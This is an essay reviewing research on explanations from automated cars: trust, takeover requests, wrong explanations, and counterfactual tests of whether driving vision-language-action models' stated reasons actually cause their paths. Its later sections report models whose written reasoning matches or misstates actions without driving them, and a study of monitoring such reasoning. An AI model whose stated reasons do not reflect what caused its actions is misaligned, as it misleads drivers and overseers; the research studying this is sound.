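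The study took place on a real road, but the automation was partly staged. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that the study used a "wizard experimenter", a person who plays the part of the machine. Passengers therefore experienced real traffic and motion, which a video can't provide, but not the mistakes of a working automated system. They also never had to take the wheel. The study is good evidence for showing robotaxi passengers what the car detects, but much weaker evidence for showing the same graphics to a driver who has fifteen seconds to take over.

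### A review of 59 studies

In 2025 a group based at Queensland University of Technology published a systematic review of this research. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, searched five databases for work from 2000 to April 2024. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for finding and selecting studies, and kept 59 of the 266 articles they identified. Their main conclusions concern four choices:

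- **Content.** Explanations of the car's reasoning work better than descriptions of its actions.
- **Timing.** The car should explain before it acts, though the best moment needs further study.
- **Medium.** Combining media works best when each conveys something different. Otherwise, a visual explanation alone is preferable.
- **Context.** Designers should adapt explanations to the driving situation.

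The conclusion about content is consistent with the on-road study because the two involve different comparisons. A reason can be better than an action message, and a display of what the car perceives is better than no display. A car that could show only one thing might still do well to show what it has detected.

The recommendation on media fits the racetrack experiment, in which learners did well when a projected line showed the path and a voice gave the reasons. It fits less well with Avetisyan and colleagues' online experiment, in which comprehension improved slightly when participants heard the words as well as read them. The conflict may come from the outcome measured, since people can dislike a repeated message even when it helps them take in more.

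The review's reliability depends on the experiments it covers. A careful search makes it harder to ignore inconvenient studies, but it can't correct the flaws of a study that tested only 32 people or gave them different events on each drive. The search period includes the Stanford and Michigan experiments, whose summaries seem to support the review's advice on content or timing more strongly than their data do. It ends before the experiments of 2025 and 2026. In the review, Zhu and colleagues call for more research on the length, timing and medium of explanations, and for real-world validation.

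Several of the same researchers later reported in *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) that in most of the reviewed work, developers had decided what the car should explain with little involvement from users, and had rarely tailored the explanations to specific driving situations. If a developer's message fails to raise trust, the fault may therefore lie in that message rather than in explanations generally. Positive results have the same limitation, because a study comparing a well-written reason with a badly written action message would favour the reason for its wording rather than its content.

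### Feeling informed and being informed

People can feel better informed by an interface without knowing more about the traffic. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information at a takeover with a version that presented none. Each of the 225 online participants used one version. Participants gave higher subjective ratings when they received information, but abstract information did not improve their objective situation awareness. They also preferred visual information alone, which agrees with the later review.

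The study had nine versions with an average of 25 people each, so comparing any two would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A smaller improvement in awareness could have gone unnoticed. Participants also sat at their own screens and did not need the information to avoid a crash.

Participants in Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment did score higher on questions about the traffic when they received explanations, perhaps because the explanations came closer to giving the answers than abstract information does. Neither experiment tested how well participants understood the car itself.

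Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report earlier research in which contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one action rather than another, improved people's understanding the most. For example, the car might explain that it is staying behind a van because a motorcycle is approaching in the next lane, and that it would otherwise overtake. A driver who hears this can predict that the car will overtake once the motorcycle has passed. If the explanation is only "Van ahead", the driver has to guess whether the car is waiting for the van to move, for a gap or for help.

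A fair test would use that prediction. The researcher could show people the same van with and without the motorcycle and ask what the car would do each time. Someone who always answers "wait" would be right half the time, so people would need to know what the motorcycle changes to score well. The researcher could also ask how confident people are. If an explanation raises confidence from 60% to 90% while accuracy stays at 50%, it has made people's understanding worse in a practical sense, because they will be less inclined to check.

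Such tests are scarce in other fields too. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), which reviews 65 user studies from different fields, criticises the evaluation of explainable AI as too technical and not focused enough on the people who use it. Involving users is an improvement, but to test their understanding, studies also have to ask them questions they can get wrong.

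### Trust as a judgement and trust as a feeling

Part of the disagreement about trust may arise because the word covers two things. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the car is competent and dependable, based on reasons such as its record in heavy rain. Affective trust is a feeling of security or goodwill towards the car. People usually have some of both, but one can be stronger than the other. A passenger may know that the car has driven a million kilometres without a serious accident and still feel unsafe when it overtakes a lorry.

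The same message can move cognitive and affective trust in opposite directions. "I can't see the lane markings, so please take over" reveals a weakness, which should lower cognitive trust on roads with worn markings. It may also seem honest and considerate, which could raise affective trust. A questionnaire that averages the two could then show no change, even though the message had a substantial effect on each.

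Several earlier results can also be read differently given this distinction. The interface that Forster and colleagues tested seemed more human as well as more trustworthy, so it may have gained affective trust. Jin and colleagues' reassuring messages made people feel better without telling them anything more about the road. The distinction could also help explain why Du and colleagues' participants ranked the car that asked permission highly but gave it lower ratings. None of these experiments separated the two kinds of trust, so this reading remains a guess.

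Affective trust has some value of its own for a level 4 passenger, who gains nothing from being frightened by a car that drives well. But it is a poor guide for a driver who may have to refuse a lane change, because a friendly voice has no bearing on whether the gap in the next lane is wide enough. The practical case for explanations depends on whether cognitive trust rises and falls with the car's actual ability.

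### What averages and rankings conceal

Even a good measure of cognitive trust can mislead if researchers average it over every situation. For example, they might average drivers' trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, across an open road, which the car handles well, and roadworks, which it doesn't.

| Drivers | Open road | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
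| With explanations | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

In this invented example, explanations reduce average trust by half a point, so a researcher who treated more trust as success would reject them. Yet only the drivers who received them know when to be careful. Hamid and colleagues cite research in which telling people how uncertain the car was helped them judge its capabilities more accurately. An effect like that would be easy to miss in an overall trust score.

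Rankings have a different weakness because they record which version people prefer but not by how much. If every participant's trust averaged 6.1 with one message and 6.0 with another, everyone would rank the first higher, and the result would look decisive although the difference hardly matters. Participants who rank several versions can also see which one contains more information and guess that the researchers expect it to rank highest.

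Ratings avoid some of these problems but often fail to detect differences. In Wiehr and colleagues' experiment, the rankings alone could suggest that early notice builds trust, while the trust ratings alone would suggest that it has no effect on it. Participants may have liked the notice because it gave them time, without thinking the car was any more reliable.

### What people do with their trust

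Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing behaviour. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* takes this approach for cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. An in-vehicle agent is a voice or character through which the car communicates with its driver. Reliable and transparent agents led to higher behavioural trust, meaning trust inferred from what drivers did. According to the paper, earlier findings on the combined effect of reliability and transparency were mixed.

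More behavioural trust is desirable only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. A driver who never overrides the car may have checked each decision and found it sound, or may have stopped checking. In a car that sometimes made mistakes, the button presses that Avgousti counted as a sign of low trust could show that passengers understood the car well.

Gaze is ambiguous too. A driver who looks at the road more after an explanation may distrust the car, or may be following the explanation's advice about where to look. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also point out that people can look straight at something, such as a mattress on a motorway, and fail to grasp what it means. An eye tracker would record that the driver looked at the mattress, but not whether the driver knew what the car was about to do.

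They nevertheless see a good use for tracking the driver's gaze. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation adds little and takes up attention if the driver has already noticed the pedestrian, but it could prevent a crash if the driver hasn't. A car that tracked the driver's eyes could explain only in the second case. This framework has not yet been tested in an experiment, and it doesn't account for how an explanation in the first case could reassure the driver that the car has noticed the pedestrian too.

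The results first reported here cover these outcomes very unevenly. A dash in the table means the comparison provides no evidence on that outcome.

| Comparison | Trust | Felt understanding | Tested understanding | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason after a takeover against none (Körber and colleagues) | No overall gain, and a fall after roadworks | Higher | – | – |
| Spoken action against no explanation (Forster and colleagues) | Higher | – | – | – |
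| Display of what the car perceived, on the road (Kim and colleagues) | Higher | Higher (felt situation awareness) | – | – |
| Takeover information against none (Colley and colleagues, 2021) | – | Higher subjective ratings overall | No gain from abstract information | – |
| Reliable and transparent agents (*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*) | – | – | – | More behavioural trust |

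### Weeks of use and other kinds of driver

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single-session studies, in which both the car and its explanations are new to participants. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, measured trust repeatedly in two simulator experiments and found that it increased during the automated drive. A rating at the end of a drive therefore partly reflects how long people have been in the car. In Beggiato and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control, trust took about five sessions to level off.

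The value of an explanation probably changes with experience too. Rakotonirainy and colleagues expect that drivers who have met a behaviour many times will stop needing an explanation of it, and that new or risky situations will revive the need. If they are right, a single session overstates the benefit of explaining routine braking, because it measures only the first few occasions. It might also understate how much explanations improve understanding, because a driver who hears twenty correct reasons over a month has more chances to learn how the car behaves than a simulator participant, who may hear three. Rakotonirainy and colleagues call for studies that follow trust as people receive explanations over long periods.

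Asking people when they want an explanation can't replace such a study. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues assembled several kinds of data on passengers' demand for explanations, which could help a car predict when to give one. But a passenger who feels comfortable may not ask about a limitation that will matter later, such as those that drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study forgot.

The participants are also unusual. Koo and colleagues tested students, Huang and colleagues mostly students, and Wiehr and colleagues people in their twenties. Young people may take in a message faster than older drivers, which would make long explanations look less harmful than they are. They also have less driving experience. Rakotonirainy and colleagues suggest that a novice in an unfamiliar situation may need a full account of the cause, whereas a brief cue may be enough for an experienced driver.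 Results from students could therefore exaggerate how much drivers in general need reasons.

Experienced drivers could also show what a good explanation contains. Rakotonirainy and colleagues are analysing how 37 of them, including driving instructors, talk about their driving on real roads. Early findings suggest that their explanations vary with the situation. The researchers plan to turn these patterns into templates for a car's messages, then test how passengers respond to them during a continuous automated drive.

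Robotaxi passengers and owners of level 3 cars could provide evidence that a laboratory can't, because they use the automation for months and could be hurt if it fails. A company could give half of its regular passengers reasons for the car's actions and the other half equally long messages without reasons, then test after a month how well each group predicts what the car will do. But people who ride in or buy automated cars have chosen to do so, so they probably trusted the cars before they received any explanations. To learn whether explanations help wary people, researchers would have to recruit some who otherwise wouldn't ride in an automated car.

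## Wrong explanations and explanations that misreport the cause

Most of the driving experiments gave people correct explanations, but a car in everyday use will sometimes give a wrong reason. People can notice some of these mistakes, such as a message about a cyclist when the person in front of the car is on foot, but they can't tell when a message describes something that is really on the road and played no part in the car's decision.

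### Errors that passengers can see

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car dealing with hazards such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only its explanation, shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud, differed. The correct version might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but called the pedestrian a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action, such as merging right when the car was slowing down.

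| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. Confidence in the driving fell by about one and a half points when only the reason was wrong, although the driving had not changed.

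The design may have exaggerated these effects. Participants saw the same scene three times and could easily tell that only the explanation differed, so some may have lowered every rating to show they had spotted the mistake. Their general trust in automated vehicles was no lower after the experiment than before, though they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

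Participants also rated each scene for risk of harm and for difficulty. For each extra point of harm, comfort was 0.43 points lower and confidence 0.22 points lower, and people were less willing to leave the driving to the car. They were more willing to do so when they rated a scene as more difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. But harmful scenes were usually difficult too (the correlation was 0.69), and with only 24 scenes in the analysis, the two effects are hard to separate.

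A wrong reason reduced comfort less in the more harmful scenes, where comfort was already lower and so had less room to fall. Satisfaction and confidence were almost half a point lower when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash than when it announced a harmless wrong action.

### Detailed explanations that expose faults

Vague wording can hide a mistake of this kind. If the car says it is stopping for a "road user", the passenger can't tell whether it has confused a pedestrian with a cyclist. In *A transparency paradox?* (2025), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a level 4 car in virtual reality. On one ride, the spoken explanations used only general words such as "vehicle", and called traffic lights a "traffic sign" without giving their colour. The other two rides had specific explanations, of which 1 in 22 contained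 an error on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. For example, the car reported that a green light was switched off. None of the errors affected the driving.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

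Passengers felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific explanations that were right except for a single error, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected the vague ones to make people feel safer. Frequent errors made passengers more anxious than either of these did. Their urge to take control was significantly stronger with frequent errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than with a single error.

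The detailed explanations exposed faults that the vague ones hid. One passenger felt less anxious with the vague explanations because it seemed that the car "has a better understanding of the surroundings". The impression was unfounded, because the researchers had edited that ride's messages to hide any detection errors.

Each ride followed a different route, which weakens the comparison. Five passengers complained of aggressive driving on the ride with the most errors in its explanations, compared with one on the ride with vague explanations. Either the route felt rougher, or the wrong explanations made ordinary driving feel worse, as they did in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment.

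### Whether lower trust was the right response

A few good manoeuvres are limited evidence of how well a car drives, and a wrong explanation can be further evidence. People may therefore have had reason to lose confidence in driving that had not changed, a result that surprised Kaufman and colleagues. If the same software detects objects for both the driving and the explanation, calling a pedestrian a cyclist reveals a fault that could matter in another situation, since cyclists move faster. The mistake may reveal nothing about the driving if a separate program writes the explanations.

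An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one car in ten has poor perception and gets half of its explanations wrong, while the others get 5% wrong. After one wrong explanation, the probability that a passenger is in a poor car rises from 10% to 53%:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53

Now suppose a separate program writes the explanations and makes mistakes equally often in good and poor cars. A wrong explanation then leaves the probability at 10%. The passenger should therefore react strongly in the earlier case and not at all in this one, but cannot tell which case applies.

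In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, the errors represented failures of the car's perception, so passengers were right to worry after hearing twelve of them. One passenger, with good reason, wanted more control "particularly at traffic lights". In Kaufman and colleagues' videos, only the messages were wrong, so viewers were mistaken to lose confidence, but their reaction was sensible because they couldn't know that. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that cars could have separate indicators for their driving and their explanations, to reassure people that the driving still works, but concede that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

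### Wrong information before a takeover

A level 3 driver has to act on what the car reports, so an error can do more than cause anxiety. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* tested 30 people in a simulator, where a small humanoid robot asked them to take over for hazards such as fog and construction. The robot's information was always right for half of them, while a third of it was wrong for the other half. On the first drive, the robot gave the reason along with the request or event, but on the second it gave the reason only if the driver asked for more information, which nine people never did.

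Drivers who received wrong information took 2.45 seconds to take over after the spoken request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others (*p* = 0.037). At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 13 metres in the extra time. The researchers think these drivers were checking the message against the road. The practical argument for explanations is that they help drivers by giving them a reason they can check, but here checking took time that a driver might not have in an emergency.

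The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the robot. They also complied with its requests about equally often on the first drive, but on the second drive the group with the unreliable robot complied less often (*p* = 0.035). The researchers conclude that hearing the reasons made people trust an unreliable robot too much, much as explanations led people to accept bad advice in the studies of AI advice.

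This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Participants ignored only 9 of about 240 requests in the whole experiment. The drive with reasons always came first, so by the second drive participants had heard many wrong statements and may have learned to doubt the robot. It is also unclear what a refusal means, because a driver who ignores a takeover request leaves the car in control and so may distrust the message while trusting the automation.

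### Reasons that are true of the road but not of the decision

If the car announces a cyclist who isn't there, the driver can look up and see the mistake. But suppose the car brakes because another car is weaving, and announces "Roadworks ahead." The driver sees the cones and accepts the explanation. A week later, the car brakes hard for a weaving vehicle on an open road. This surprises the driver, who had concluded that the car brakes for roadworks.

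An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, and every statement in it about the road can be true. In most of the experiments where people rated explanations, participants couldn't have told faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because they could judge only whether a message fitted what they saw. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to examine how the car produces it.

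### A planner, a model of the scene and a language generator

Wiehr and colleagues proposed in 2020 to build the explanation into the process that decides on a handover:

1. A planner uses a simplified model of the world to simulate where the car's current decisions will lead. The model contains features such as the car's position and speed, and actions such as accelerating and changing lanes.
2. A second component checks the simulated future for danger. It uses description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about objects. It asks whether the sequence of future states matches any of a set of dangerous situations, and reports a higher level of criticality when it finds more matches or more severe ones.
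3. The planner looks for another course of action that avoids the danger, and the car requests a handover if it can't handle the situation reliably alone.
4. A language generator turns the logical description of the danger into a sentence.

For the red car, one dangerous situation might be "a vehicle that keeps changing lanes is beside us where the lane narrows". If the automated car can avoid this by dropping back, the driver can carry on with the puzzle. Otherwise, the car hands over control because the situation matches that description, and it can give the description as its reason. Without the red car, there would be no match and probably no handover, so this reason is faithful to the cause in a way that a plausible sentence about roadworks is not.

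This applies only to the handover. The planner checks the decisions of a separate driving system, so it can't explain why that system chose to brake. The system can also recognise only the dangers that its designers have described.

The sentence could be wrong even if the logic is right. Wiehr and colleagues had too few example sentences to cover every situation, so they planned to use methods that can learn from limited data. They also planned to check the message's information density automatically to avoid overloading the driver, but that wouldn't show whether the sentence matches the logic. The paper doesn't test the design's accuracy, and the later user study tested only how drivers responded to the messages.

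### Reasons written to fit an action

A simpler method is to observe what the car does and then find a reason that fits. Omeiza and colleagues did roughly this to generate the explanations for their virtual rides. A tree-based model predicted the car's action from the objects around it. If the prediction was correct, the program built a sentence from the features that had most influenced it. If it was wrong, the program used fixed rules and the simulator's record to produce a reason. The researchers then edited the wording and timing.

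This was a practical way to write messages for an experiment on passengers, but it would be a seriously flawed way to explain a real car's decisions. A model can correctly predict that the car will brake without using the same information as the car. If the cones and the red car were both present, a prediction based on the cones would be right even if the red car caused the braking.

Developers can also use this kind of reason as training data. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) starts with a recorded drive and extracts what the car did from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. Several AI models then propose reasons for the action based on the scene, and the program keeps the reason on which they agree most. The paper acknowledges that the recorded movement alone doesn't determine the driver's intention. Agreement among the models doesn't determine it either, since they could all pick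 the most obvious object in the scene. A driving model trained on such examples learns which reasons usually go with which actions.

### Driving models that write before they act

Newer systems seem to avoid the problem by producing the reason before the action. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, writes about the scene, and then outputs a path for the car. The text might be a single sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", or a longer chain of reasoning.

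The order alone doesn't show that the text influenced the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, reports that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. Developers have a practical reason to do this, since writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Even a model that uses the text as an input to path planning may have learned to ignore most of it.

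Researchers can test whether the stated reason controls the model's path by changing the reason while keeping the images the same. If replacing "Nudge right" with "Nudge left" doesn't change the path, the reason was not controlling it.

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran this test on four models for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the driving decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or inserted a decision from another scene.

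Any change of wording can slightly affect a model's output, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. They measured the average distance between the original path and the new one, then subtracted the distance produced by the paraphrase. For Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 model, rewriting the decision to give a false reason moved the path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing did. Blanking the camera images moved it 3.28 metres, so the false reason had about 19% of that effect.

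| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

The percentages compare the effect of each change with the effect of blanking that model's cameras. The researchers tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other models, but AutoVLA, which they ran on both sets, showed the same general pattern on each.

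AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what the text meant. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three kinds of false decision. It shares its architecture with Alpamayo-R1 but was trained further with reinforcement learning, which may have made it rely more on its own text, though one pair of models is not enough to be sure.

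A small effect is not necessarily a safety fault, because the car should ignore text that directs it towards a truck its cameras can see. But the cameras are then determining the path, and a passenger who is given the text as the cause learns little about how the car decides. The distances also show only that the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the false reason specified.

### Matching the action without causing it

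A stated reason can match the action almost every time and still have no effect on the action. Manalu and colleagues checked which side the path ended on in the unaltered scenes where a model's text specified left or right.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (first set of scenes) | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
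| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the text and the path. For the two Alpamayo models, the text matched the path no more often than expected by chance.

The test may be unfair to Alpamayo. Its text often describes a nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left may still end up on the right if it then returns to its lane or follows a bend to the right. AutoVLA's endpoints were seven metres apart, which suggests larger manoeuvres, such as turns, that are easier to classify.

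*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a similar contrast using a driving simulator and different measures. ORION's reasoning matched its actions well but didn't cause them, while Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning matched its actions poorly but did influence them. In both papers, judging a model only by how well its words match its driving would favour the less faithful model.

A car can only partly check its own explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor, while the car is driving, whether its stated reasoning is consistent with its path. Such a monitor could catch a car that announces a move to the left and then goes right, but not one that brakes for a weaving vehicle and gives traffic cones as the reason, because braking is consistent with both.

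### Removing the cause from the scene

Researchers can also change the images rather than the text. For three of the models, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object named in each model's explanation, including its shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. If a stopped truck had caused the nudge to the right, removing it should change both the stated reason and the path.

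The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as present or relevant, so the text reflected what was in the images. The paths didn't always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

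In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify causes. They divided the objects in a scene into those that affect the car now (such as a green light), those that could soon affect it (a pedestrian waiting at the kerb) and those that are merely visible (a parked car). They put 7,285 questions to 13 models, 10 of them built for driving. Some questions were about what would happen if an object were removed or a light changed.

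The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four models did worse than chance. Each driving model scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose model with the same language component. Training a model to drive may therefore make it worse at explaining what matters on the road.

Models that answered more questions correctly were not significantly better at predicting how the car's path should change in the altered scene. With only about ten driving models, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate one. Still, a model that answers questions about causes well does not necessarily use the same knowledge to drive.

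Until a developer can show that a model's text influences its driving, the car could report only what it has detected, such as "Red car changing lanes ahead." The driver can check that by looking, whereas "Braking because the red car is changing lanes" adds a claim about the car's decision that the driver can't check. The shorter message is easier for the developer to defend, but a driver who hears it just as the car brakes will probably assume that the car is braking because of the red car.
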